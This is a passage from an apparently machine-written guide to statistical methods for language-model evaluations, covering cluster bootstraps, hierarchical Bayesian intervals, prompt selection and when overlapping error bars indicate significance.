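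The exact test is exact only under a narrow hypothesis, that the two models' labels are interchangeable within each prompt or family. Two models can have equal average rates without satisfying it. Suppose A is 5 points worse than B on nine prompts in ten and 45 points better on the tenth, so that their averages are equal. Ignoring reply noise, 43 percent of studies with eight prompts would include only prompts where A is worse. All eight differences would then have the same sign, giving a p-value of 0.008. The t test fails here too, because neither method can account for a kind of prompt that the study missed.

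### The wild cluster bootstrap

Some studies need a regression, for instance to separate the effect of an instruction from the effects of language and wording. The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed, extends sign flipping to that setting:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest fixed at zero, and record the residuals (the gaps between the actual and fitted scores).
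2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On tails, reverse the sign of every residual in it.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted scores, refit the full regression to these artificial data, and compute the t statistic for the effect with clustered standard errors.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t statistics at least as large, in either direction, as the real one.

This is equivalent to the sign-flip test when applied to the average of one difference per prompt. The residuals equal the differences because the true difference is fixed at zero. Flipping signs leaves their squares unchanged, so a larger average always means a larger t statistic. The p-value in the running example is therefore still 0.04, and the lower limit for five prompts is also the same.

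*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) used the wild bootstrap to check a regression with 22 writing tasks as its clusters. The p-value for the main effect rose from 0.0002 with the ordinary clustered test to 0.0018 with 4,999 bootstrap draws. The conclusion held, but an effect with an ordinary p-value of 0.03 might not have survived a similar correction.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is a less reassuring case. It tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 84 replies to each of 20 items. One interaction involving compliance with harmful requests had a p-value of 0.025 by the usual large-sample test and 0.18 by a studentized bootstrap that resampled whole items. Harmful compliance was so rare that it almost vanished in some resamples, which made the standard errors unstable. The study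 noted that 99.5 percent of the resamples kept the same sign and treated 0.025 as its main result. That seems too generous, because the large-sample test relies on having many clusters, and the share of resamples with one sign overstates the evidence when clusters are few. The effect is better described as unresolved. The wild bootstrap keeps every item in every artificial data set, so it avoids resamples with almost no harmful compliance, but its usual form is for linear regression and this study used logistic regression.

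The wild bootstrap can fail badly when the factor of interest varies between prompts and only a few prompts include it. If only two of twelve prompts mention a reward, for example, the estimated effect of the reward depends heavily on those two clusters. A paired design, with each prompt written both with and without the reward, removes this problem.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes the prompts and the replies together. For yes-or-no scores a common version is

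number of 1s for prompt i ~ Binomial(k, pᵢ)

log-odds of pᵢ = μ + bᵢ, with bᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ)

where k is the number of replies, pᵢ is the prompt's own rate, μ is the log-odds for a typical prompt and τ is the standard deviation between prompts. The researcher supplies a prior for μ and one for τ, and software then draws thousands of combinations of values in proportion to how plausible the prior and the data together make them. An interval comes from the percentiles of those draws. Prompts with few replies are pulled towards the overall level, which statisticians call partial pooling.

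The average rate over all prompts can differ from the typical prompt's rate. If the typical prompt has a rate of 5 percent and τ is 2, the average is about 13 percent, because a minority of prompts have very high rates. Converting an estimate of μ directly into a percentage gives the typical prompt's rate, which in this case would understate how often the behaviour occurs.

A Bayesian interval is useful with few prompts because it includes the uncertainty about τ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared ways of dividing up the variation in agents' scores and found that single best estimates left out part of this uncertainty. On several benchmarks, the Bayesian interval for the variance between models reached zero, so the data were compatible with no real difference between the models. The paper recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods for sparse data.

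But with few prompts, the interval depends heavily on the prior for τ. A simplified model that treats model A's prompt averages as normal shows this. If the priors treat all values of the mean and of the logarithm of the standard deviation between prompts as equally plausible, the 95 percent interval is exactly the t interval, 17 to 63 percent. If the prior instead fixes that standard deviation at 10 points, the interval is 32 to 48 percent. Both intervals come from the same data, and the second is narrower only because of the researcher's assumption. The LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* describes the limiting case, in which there is only one study and the prior alone determines the estimated variation between studies. A single prompt would provide just as little information about the variation between prompts.

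In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that an explicit prior can be criticised, and they recommend simulating data from it beforehand to check that the results look reasonable. Their first example shows why that check is needed. Its prior for the spread between two domains, coding and reasoning, puts 95 percent of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 points either side of a rate of 50 percent. The estimated accuracies were much further apart, at 47 and 84 percent. About 8,000 answers easily outweighed the prior, but ten prompts like model A's, whose rates run from 0 to 100 percent, would outweigh it less, and the interval would be too narrow.

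Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated clusters of questions. They drew a language model's overall accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, gave each cluster its own accuracy around that value, and then generated right and wrong answers. They compared formula-based, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without allowance for the clusters. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size, and clustered standard errors were not enough in small samples.

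As in the paper's test of single rates, the simulated data came from the distributions that the Bayesian model assumes, which favours that model. The comparison also left out the obvious competitor, a t interval on cluster averages. The results are good evidence against using intervals of ±1.96 clustered standard errors with few clusters, but weaker evidence that a study needs a Bayesian model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on real evaluations. The first two methods ignore the grouping and gave biased estimates, which can make models look significantly different when they are not. On an agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian estimates of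 how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Partial pooling and the prior both stabilize an estimate when data are scarce, whether or not the estimate is accurate. The bootstrap does not change the point estimate, so the shifts came from the averages or regressions it was resampling. The result supports using hierarchical models for unbalanced data with several levels, but it does not establish their coverage, or how often their intervals contain the true value, with eight prompts.

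Hierarchical models can also relax assumptions that simpler methods make. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by text similarity when the clusters are unlabelled. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* adds a term for repeated runs that vary more than independent replies would, a pattern it reports on both a mathematics competition and an agent benchmark. For a plain rate from a balanced study, the t interval involves fewer choices. A team that uses a hierarchical model on a handful of prompts should report the result under at least two priors for τ, so readers can see how much of the interval's width comes from the data.

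### Claims about the listed prompts, and how they got on the list

Researchers can also give up the wider claim and treat the prompts as a fixed list. In the running example, the fixed-list interval of 8 to 22 points supports a statement such as "A shows this behaviour more often than B on these ten prompts", which is enough to check whether a change to a model has reduced a known problem. Researchers need to state this restriction wherever they report the number, including in the abstract.

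Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Emergent misalignment is when a model behaves badly on many subjects after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study by Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on 8 selected questions, and in 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

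A wider interval might not have accounted for that gap. If the rates for the eight questions had a standard deviation of 15 points, the t interval around 20 percent would run from 7 to 33 and exclude 6. The interval estimates the average rate for questions chosen in the same way as the eight, and the 48 were a different set, so each figure may be right for its own kind of question. Nadaf therefore reports every rate with the set of questions it came from.

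Nadaf also treats the prompt rather than the reply as the unit of inference and uses permutation or sign-flip tests. The study tested whether removing certain internal features during training would prevent the misalignment. Without the intervention, 27.7 percent of 2,100 replies were misaligned (interval 21 to 35 percent). Treating the replies as independent would have narrowed the interval to 26 to 30 percent. With the intervention, none of the replies to the 83 prompts were misaligned, so a test adds little.

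The original eight questions still account for 400 of every 700 replies, because each received 50 replies per training run, while each of the other 75 prompts received 4. If the 27.7 percent is a plain share of replies, as the wording suggests, those eight questions carry 57 percent of the weight. When replies to the same prompt are very similar, 83 prompts weighted this way provide only about as much information as 23 equally weighted ones. Averaging within each prompt first would weight all the prompts equally.

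Selecting prompts by their results can distort a comparison as well as a rate. If the researchers in the running example had kept only the five prompts on which A did worst, they would have reported a rate of 66 percent for A instead of 40, and a gap between A and B of 22 points instead of 15. Prompts chosen to provoke a behaviour are useful for finding out whether it exists. To estimate how common it is, researchers need a fresh set, drawn by a rule they wrote down before seeing any replies, and preferably at random from a larger pool.

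## Why 95 percent intervals make a strict overlap test, and where 83 percent comes from

Most readers of an evaluation see a chart with a result and an error bar for each model, and many judge whether two models differ by checking whether the bars overlap. Under the overlap test, which formalizes this habit, two models count as different if and only if their intervals do not overlap. With 95 percent intervals, this test is much stricter than the ordinary test of a difference and misses many real differences, but with intervals of about 83 percent the two tests nearly agree.

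This section assumes two independent estimates with roughly normal errors, such as the rates of a behaviour on two unrelated sets of prompts, and standard errors of similar size unless noted otherwise. Models A and B answered the same prompts, so their rates are not independent and the figures below do not apply to them.

### How far apart the estimates have to be

Let the higher estimate be m₁ with standard error s₁, and the lower one m₂ with standard error s₂. If each interval extends z standard errors either side, the higher one starts at m₁ − z·s₁ and the lower one ends at m₂ + z·s₂. The intervals do not overlap when the first of these numbers is greater than the second, which means

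m₁ − m₂ > z (s₁ + s₂)

The ordinary test at the 5 percent level requires

m₁ − m₂ > 1.96 √(s₁² + s₂²)

where the square root is the standard error of the difference when the correlation is zero. If s₁ and s₂ are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, the ordinary test uses the length of the long side. The overlap test uses the two short sides laid end to end, which is always a greater length.

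The overlap test is stricter because it adds the two margins of error in full. The difference would be off by that much if one estimate were too high by its whole margin and the other too low by its whole margin, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. If both standard errors equal s, 95 percent intervals stop overlapping at a difference of 3.92s, while the ordinary test requires only 2.77s.

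Under these assumptions, a difference is always significant when the two 95 percent intervals do not overlap, but it can also be significant when they overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) describe this asymmetry for large samples in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*.

Many charts instead show bars of one standard error either side of the estimate. If these bars overlap, the difference is not significant under the ordinary test, because it is less than s₁ + s₂, while the test's threshold, 1.96 √(s₁² + s₂²), is always at least 1.386 (s₁ + s₂). If they do not overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. When the standard errors are equal, overlap alone therefore cannot show whether a difference between 2s and 3.92s is significant, whether the chart uses one-standard-error bars or 95 percent intervals.

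### False positives and missed differences

If two independent estimates have the same standard error s and their 95 percent intervals just touch, the estimates differ by 3.92s. The standard error of that difference is √2 × s, so the difference is 2.77 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were zero, a normally distributed estimate would land at least that far away, in either direction, 0.56 percent of the time. The overlap test therefore has a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent, roughly a ninth of the intended 5 percent.

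This protection reduces power. Suppose the true difference is 2.80 times its standard error, the size at which the ordinary test has 80 percent power. The overlap test requires an observed difference of 2.77 standard errors, just below the true difference, so it detects the difference only about half the time (51 percent).

The table gives the same calculation for other intervals. The last column uses the same true difference, which the ordinary test detects 80 percent of the time.

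| Interval plotted | Standard errors either side | False positive rate of the overlap test | Power of the overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error (68%) | 1.00 | 15.7% | 92% |
| 83% | 1.37 | 5.2% | 81% |
| 84% | 1.41 | 4.7% | 79% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.0% | 68% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 0.03% | 20% |

To get back to 80 percent power with 95 percent intervals, a study would need about 66 percent more prompts in each group. The overlap test loses even more power in very small samples. In *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010) considered a case with nine observations per group and a true gap of 0.8 standard deviations. The t test would detect that gap 36 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for the overlap test, given the two sample standard deviations in their example. The overlap test is even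 stricter here because each interval uses a t multiplier for only nine observations, while the t test pools all eighteen.

One-standard-error bars err the other way. Reading a gap between them as a difference produces a false positive in about one comparison in six.

### Solving for the level

To make the overlap test match the ordinary test, set the two thresholds equal. With equal standard errors,

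z × 2s = 1.96 × √2 × s

so z = 1.96/√2 = 1.386. A normal variable lies within 1.386 standard deviations of its mean 83.4 percent of the time, so the matching interval is an 83.4 percent interval.

The 83 percent level follows only from the choice of a 5 percent false positive rate, the comparison of exactly two estimates and the assumption of equal standard errors. A 1 percent test would need intervals of about 93 percent, and a 10 percent test would need intervals of about 75 or 76 percent. Unequal standard errors also change the required level.

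Small samples change the 83 percent level only modestly, as long as the intervals use t multipliers. When the two sample standard deviations are equal, Maghsoodloo and Huang's formula gives 79.8 percent for two observations per group, 82.8 percent for ten, and 83.4 percent for about a hundred.

Some papers call it the 83 percent rule and others the 84 percent rule, but the choice makes no practical difference. The exact figure is about 83.4, which rounds to 83. With 83 percent intervals, however, the test's false positive rate is slightly above 5 percent, and 84 is the first whole number that keeps it below.

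### An example with two groups of prompts

Suppose the researchers in the running example want to know whether model A shows the unwanted behaviour more often when people ask about money than when they ask about health. They write 100 prompts on each subject, with no prompt in one group related to any in the other, and sample 20 replies to each prompt. The average rate is 40 percent on money and 30 percent on health. The prompt averages in each group have a standard deviation of 32.7 points, as in the original study, so each rate has a standard error of 3.3 points.

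| Bars shown | Money | Health | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 36.7 to 43.3% | 26.7 to 33.3% | No |
| 83.4% interval | 35.5 to 44.5% | 25.5 to 34.5% | No |
| 95% interval | 33.6 to 46.4% | 23.6 to 36.4% | Yes, by 2.8 points |

The difference of 10 points has a standard error of √(3.27² + 3.27²), or 4.6 points. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 19 points, and the p-value is 0.03. A reader who took the overlapping 95 percent bars as evidence of no difference would be wrong.

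If the rate on health had been 32 percent, the difference would have been 8 points, with a p-value of 0.08. The 83.4 percent intervals would overlap, consistent with the non-significant result. The one-standard-error bars would still be more than a point apart, and many readers would take that gap as a difference.

With these standard errors, the ordinary test needs a gap of 9.1 points and the 95 percent overlap test needs 12.8.

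A reader who has only the chart can still do the ordinary test. If two 95 percent bars extend w₁ and w₂ either side of their estimates, the difference between the estimates is significant when it is greater than √(w₁² + w₂²). Here that is √(6.4² + 6.4²), or 9.1 points, so the observed difference of 10 points is significant. The statistician John Sall showed the same formula graphically by drawing a circle around each mean, with a radius equal to its 95 percent margin of error. When two circles cross at right angles, the p-value is exactly 0.05, by Pythagoras' theorem. The test also works for bars of unequal length.

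### From Browne's tables to the 84 percent rule

People mostly discovered the rule independently of one another. In 1979 Browne published detailed tables showing how far apart two intervals must be for a significant difference, given their sample sizes and relative lengths. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, an article on how to read overlapping intervals, reports that Browne found no simple way to summarise the tables. The only rule Browne considered universal was that means with overlapping one-standard-error bars are never significantly different.

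Statisticians who publish school results can't know which schools a parent will want to compare, so they can't publish every test in advance. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, therefore proposed drawing each school's interval at a length that lets readers make their own comparisons, with the false positive rate correct on average. When the standard errors are equal, the bars extend 1.39 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives an 83.4 percent interval. Similarly, people who publish language-model leaderboards can't know which models a reader will want to compare.

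Schenker and Gentleman were responding to a mistake, not designing a chart. According to Cumming, they found more than 60 articles in health sciences journals in which researchers judged significance by whether intervals overlapped. They concluded that nobody should use this method for formal testing unless they know its deficiencies and lack the information needed for a better test.

In 2000, according to Maghsoodloo and Huang, Payton and co-workers found by simulation that checking intervals of about 85 percent for overlap gave a test at the 5 percent level. In *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003) used algebra and further simulations to revise the interval level to 83.4 percent for equal standard errors. They were writing for insect scientists and recommended the method for situations with no standard test, such as comparing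 effective doses estimated from two separate regressions.

*Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* (Corotto, 2020) traces the underlying idea, which is older than any of these papers, to the statistician John Tukey. Two means count as different when they are more than a certain distance apart. If each mean has a bar extending half that distance on either side, the bars separate exactly when the means are far enough apart. Corotto lists several researchers who unknowingly repeated this work and gave the bars their own names, including "statistical significance bars" and "inferential confidence intervals".

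### What the simulations tested

In their 2000 simulations, Payton's group drew 10,000 pairs of samples from the same normal distribution at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the 95 percent intervals did not overlap. Every such case was a false positive, because both samples came from the same distribution. The false positive rate rose from 0.39 percent with 5 observations per sample to 0.55 percent with 50, close to the large-sample value of 0.56 percent.

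MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, extended the test to skewed intervals, which are longer on one side than the other. Ecologists often estimate animal densities with software that reports such intervals but offers no simple test of a difference. The simulation drew 10,000 pairs of samples from each of 48 log-normal distributions and built intervals at every whole-number level from 75 to 95 percent. In one setting, which the paper presents as typical, the 83 percent intervals overlapped in 94.9 percent of cases, the 84 percent intervals in 95.4 percent, and the 95 percent intervals in 99.5 percent.

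The formula for normal estimates gives 94.8, 95.3 and 99.4 percent, so the skewed intervals overlapped almost exactly as often as symmetric ones would. Across the 24 settings in the paper's larger table, the chosen level was 84 percent in 17, 83 percent in six and 85 percent in one. Each was apparently the lowest level at which at least 95 percent of the pairs overlapped, which explains the paper's 84 percent rule.

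This agreement is weaker support for the rule than it seems. MacGregor-Fors and Payton predicted it because the logarithm of a log-normal variable is normal. If two intervals are built on the log scale, converting them back keeps their endpoints in the same order, so it can't change whether they overlap. The distributions were also only slightly skewed, with a skewness (a measure that is zero for a symmetric distribution) of at most about 0.2. The observed rate in 20 independent replies has a skewness of about 0.9 when the true rate is 5 percent, so the simulation does not cover studies of rare behaviours.

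The paper also does not examine power. It argues that 84 percent intervals must detect more real differences than 95 percent intervals, but this is true of any shorter interval.

MacGregor-Fors and Payton tell readers to multiply the standard error by 1.372 for an 84 percent interval, a small error that later work has repeated. That multiplier gives an 83 percent interval, and the correct one for 84 percent is 1.405. The error itself does no harm, because it only raises the test's false positive rate from 4.7 to 5.2 percent.

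### How researchers read error bars

The best-known evidence on how people read these charts is *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), a survey by Belia and colleagues. They invited authors of journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. The 473 who responded moved one mean until they judged the difference just significant at the 5 percent level.

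*How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), a blog post that discusses the survey, gives the average results. Respondents should have placed the means where the p-value was 0.05. They placed them where it was about 0.009 with 95 percent intervals and about 0.109 with one-standard-error bars.

Bars that just touch give a p-value of 0.006 if they are 95 percent intervals and 0.16 if they show one standard error. The average settings are fairly close to these, so many respondents were probably looking for the point where the bars separate, whichever kind they saw. This made them too strict with 95 percent intervals and too lenient with standard error bars. Belia and colleagues also found that many respondents overlooked whether the two means came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same people.

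The survey is two decades old and covers only those who chose to answer, but the misreading persists. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the belief that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference among current errors.

Cumming kept the bars as they were and tried to teach readers to interpret them better. The "rules of eye" in *Inference by eye* express the overlap of two 95 percent intervals as a share of one arm, which is the distance from an estimate to the end of its bar.

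| Overlap of two 95% intervals | Cumming's approximate p-value | Exact p-value, equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A whole arm | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Half an arm | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| None, bars just touching | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| A gap of half an arm | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Cumming found the rules accurate enough for averages when both samples have at least 10 observations and neither interval is more than twice as long as the other. In the example of money and health, the bars overlap by 2.8 points, which is 44 percent of the 6.4-point length of each arm, so the rule correctly indicates a p-value below 0.05. Similar rules worked for two independent proportions, even near 0 or 100 percent, as long as neither of the overlapping arms was more than twice as long as the other.

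### Whether to plot 83 percent intervals

The argument for 83 percent bars is that readers will compare bars regardless of the caption, so a chart should use bars for which the comparison works. *Independent t-tests and the 83% confidence interval*, a blog post that derives the level in a few lines, makes this case for readers who judge results by eye. Miratrix, in *Calibrating error bars to ease group comparisons*, also complains about charts whose error bars don't help readers compare groups. Belia and colleagues' survey supports the premise, since its respondents seem to have treated separation between bars as the sign of a significant difference.

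Cumming's main objection is that readers will mistake an 83 percent bar for a 95 percent one. An 83 percent interval misses the true value in one study in six, instead of one in twenty. This matters in safety evaluations, where readers often care about the upper end of a single bar. If a chart shows an 83 percent interval of 25.5 to 34.5 percent for the health prompts, a reader may conclude that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 34.5 percent. Over many studies, the true rate would be above the upper end about 8 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a 95 percent interval.

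A caption may not prevent this confusion, and some add to it. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment on cheating at dice. Its error bars are adjusted so that two estimates differ at the 5 percent level if their bars do not overlap, but the caption calls them "adjusted 95% confidence intervals". A reader who notices only the number will mistake them for ordinary 95 percent intervals, which are longer.

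The survey also counts against the proposal. Many respondents did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, the two most familiar kinds of error bar. Readers would have to distinguish a third kind that looks identical, when many researchers already confuse the first two.

A second objection is that researchers can nearly always test the difference directly. Payton and colleagues recommended the overlap method for cases without a standard test, and MacGregor-Fors and Payton had in mind ecologists whose software produced only intervals. Evaluation researchers have the individual scores, so for two unrelated groups of prompts they can bootstrap the difference as before, but resample each group separately. This gives an interval for the size of the difference, which two separate bars don't show directly.

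The case for 83 percent bars is stronger for readers who see only the published chart. But these readers can also compare results using 95 percent bars, either by calculating the width of the interval for the difference as √(w₁² + w₂²) or by using Cumming's half-arm rule, and they can still interpret each bar on its own. On balance, clearly labeled 95 percent bars are the better default, along with a reported interval for any difference that the text discusses. The 83 percent level is useful for a chart made solely for comparison, if the caption gives the level and explains what it means when two bars don't overlap.

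### What language-model studies plot

No language-model study appears to plot 83 or 84 percent intervals. The more common problem is bars that are too short and not clearly labelled. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo writes that when AI companies' charts have error bars, they almost always show one standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, labels its bars only as a "range". Anthropic said that some recent bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but did not say whether they showed a standard error or an interval. If this means resampling replies to a fixed set of problems, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. METR was the only organisation Arawjo had found using labelled 95 percent intervals.

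Arawjo recommends 95 percent intervals as the default and says their strictness in comparisons is arguably good, because benchmarks measure ability imperfectly. In a footnote, Arawjo suggests that a chart with gradually fading bars might start the fade at the 90 percent level to offset the strictness. The essay opens with a chart on which GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner, but the bars overlap once Arawjo doubles their length. Doubling is the right correction for the intervals, but the overlap does not show that the lead is due to chance. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, a lead of 3 standard errors has a p-value of 0.03 even though the 95 percent intervals overlap.

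Published papers vary in how they interpret 95 percent intervals. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which estimates models' ability from both their answers and the length of their reasoning, states the inequality between the two thresholds and uses it correctly. If one model's interval lies entirely above another's, the paper concludes that the first model is better at the 0.05 level. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) takes non-overlapping bootstrap intervals as confirmation that the strongest models differ from mid-range ones. Both papers infer a difference from non-overlap, which is safe as long as the intervals are wide enough.

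Overlapping intervals need more care. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of automatic grading for radiology reports, found that several of its best methods had overlapping intervals and advised caution about ranking them. It then ran paired tests on the differences, since all the methods had graded the same cases. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models and people at predicting the success of 30 business projects. It warned that comparing separate intervals could mislead because all the forecasters were predicting outcomes for the same projects, so it bootstrapped the difference between each pair of forecasters.

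*HUME* (2025) uses a looser rule. It compares people with embedding models (programs that turn text into lists of numbers) on 26 combinations of task and language. It calls a model significantly different from people if the model's score falls outside the 95 percent interval for human performance, and treats this as equivalent to a p-value below 0.05. That would be correct if the model's score had no sampling error. If the score is an independent estimate with the same standard error, s, as the human one, the false positive rate is about 17 percent, because the rule requires a difference of 1.96s instead of 2.77s.

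On one task, recognising toxic comments, people scored 73.3 percent on 45 texts, with an interval of 59 to 84 percent. The best model scored 86.7 percent. *HUME* marks this difference as significant. If the model's score also came from 45 texts and the two scores were independent, the ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.11. If people and the model worked on the same texts, only a paired test could show whether the difference is significant.

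### Overlapping averages and overlapping outputs

Two models can have clearly different averages even though most of their individual replies would get similar scores. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of an average and narrows as researchers collect more replies, while the spread of individual scores stays the same.

Suppose a judge grades one model's replies to 1,000 prompts and another model's replies to 1,000 unrelated prompts, with one reply per prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are 60 and 55, and the scores in both groups are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20. Each average has a standard error of 0.63, so the 95 percent intervals are well apart, at 58.8 to 61.2 and 53.8 to 56.2, and the p-value is far below 0.001. Yet the two distributions of scores share 90 percent of their area, and a random reply from the model with the lower average scores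 higher than a random reply from the other model 43 percent of the time.

The same is true of yes-or-no scores. If model A shows the unwanted behaviour in 40 percent of replies and model B in 25 percent, the two distributions overlap by 85 percent. This is the sum of the smaller share with the behaviour, 25 percent, and the smaller share without it, 60 percent. Collecting more data would not reduce that overlap, although enough data would establish the 15-point difference.

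Statisticians have separate methods for studying the overlap of distributions. *Combining Stochastics Tendency and Distribution Overlap* (2023) proposes a test that combines a measure of this overlap with the probability that a random value from one group is lower than a random value from the other. These measures describe what a user would notice from one reply to the next, while the interval for a difference in averages shows how well the study measured the overall gap.

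Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error can ruin an overlap test. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a systematic review of pacemakers that adjust to exercise, describes calculating 84 percent intervals by multiplying each standard deviation by 1.37. It cites MacGregor-Fors and Payton, whose instructions use a standard deviation only because the one reported by a particular ecology program is already the standard error of the estimate. In ordinary patient data, the standard deviation measures the spread between patients. With 20 patients in a group, intervals calculated this way would be about 4.5 times too wide. They would separate only if the averages differed by more than 2.74 standard deviations, so the test would miss almost any real treatment effect.

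## When the 83 percent rule misleads on evaluation data

The 83 percent level is right when the two estimates are independent, their standard errors are equal, and the plotted intervals have the correct width. Comparisons of language models rarely meet all three conditions. Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, which makes the rule far too strict, and small samples often produce intervals that are too short, which makes it too lenient.

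### The right level for any pair

Suppose two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r over repeated studies. (For two averages over the same prompts, the correlation between the models' prompt averages is an estimate of r.) Intervals that extend z standard errors either side stop overlapping exactly where the ordinary test becomes significant if

z (s₁ + s₂) = 1.96 √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

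Let q be the ratio of the larger standard error to the smaller. Dividing both sides by the smaller one gives

z = 1.96 √(1 + q² − 2rq) / (1 + q)

With q = 1 and r = 0, this is the familiar 1.386, or an 83.4 percent interval.

Afshartous and Preston (2010), in *Confidence intervals for dependent data*, extended Goldstein and Healy's method to correlated estimates with unequal variances, and offered the results as rules of thumb for exploring data. Radean (2023), in *The Significance of Differences Interval*, proves that z always lies between 0 and 1.96. So if 95 percent intervals are wide enough, two that don't overlap always indicate a significant difference, whatever the correlation and the ratio, but this isn't guaranteed for 83 percent intervals.

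The formula in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong and Poirier, 2025) needs checking before use. The paper's expression for z is equivalent to the one above, apart from its sign, but its second equation is missing a bracket and is labelled as the probability of overlap when it describes the probability of non-overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors and 83.4 percent intervals, the equation as printed gives 9 percent. With the bracket restored, it gives 5 percent, which is how often the intervals fail to overlap when there is no true difference.

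The table applies the formula to several pairs. The last column uses a true difference that the ordinary test would detect 80 percent of the time when it allows for the correlation.

| Ratio of standard errors | Correlation | Right level | False positive rate of the 83.4% rule | Power of the 83.4% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 83.4% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 85.6% | 6.3% | 83% |
| 3 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.0% | 85% |
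| 10 | 0 | 92.7% | 12.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 75.4% | 1.9% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67.3% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 51.2% | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 40.9% | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 91.0% | 11.0% | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 95.0% | 16.6% | 92% |

### Unequal standard errors

For independent groups with equally spread out scores, the ratio of standard errors is 2 when one group has four times as many prompts as the other. The 83 percent rule then has a false positive rate of about 6 percent, which few readers would worry about. A ratio of 3 requires nine times as many prompts, for example 180 in one group and 20 in the other, and raises the rate to 8 percent.

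Armstrong and Poirier report a similar range from their reanalysis of an experiment in which people of different political leanings chose which of two students should receive a scholarship. The false positive rate of 84 percent intervals was between 4.7 and 7.9 percent, depending on which two groups were compared. Independent estimates would produce that range if the ratio of their standard errors ran from 1 to a little over 3.

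As one estimate becomes much more precise than the other, the right level approaches 95 percent. Baguley (2011), in *Calculating and graphing within-subject confidence intervals for ANOVA*, explains that the more precise estimate then behaves like a known value. The same applies when comparing a model's rate with a fixed limit, such as a company's requirement that fewer than 5 percent of replies be harmful. The limit has no sampling error, so the model's rate needs a 95 percent interval. With an 83 percent interval, a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit would appear to differ from it in one study in six.

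The level also depends on how researchers calculate the standard error of the difference. Radean gives an example with 60 observations in one group and 40 in the other, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. Radean assumes equal population variances to keep the example simple, and gets a level of 81.6 percent. Without that assumption, the level is about 87 percent. Radean's software can calculate it either way.

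### Shared prompts

Correlation has a much larger effect. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, and Miller expects their scores to be positively correlated even when the models are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly what Wang's measurements imply for benchmarks with one answer per question, the right confidence level is about 67 percent. The 83 percent rule, which was meant to be less strict than the 95 percent overlap test, is then exactly as strict as that test is for independent groups, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent and 51 percent power.

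On one of the four tests in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, for example, GLM-4.5 scored 85.7 percent (interval 83.9 to 87.3) and Kimi-K2 scored 83.5 percent (81.6 to 85.3). The intervals overlap, and would still overlap slightly at the 83 percent level. The p-value would be about 0.09 if the scores were independent, but about 0.02 if both models faced the same items and their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Any correlation above roughly 0.23 would make the difference significant, but readers can't work out the correlation from the published intervals.

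*ActReview* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews, is more cautious. It avoids strong claims about small differences when the intervals overlap, and treats differences below two percentage points as trends unless human judgements and other measures support them. This helps prevent false claims, but if the systems reviewed the same papers, it also discards real differences that a paired interval would have detected.

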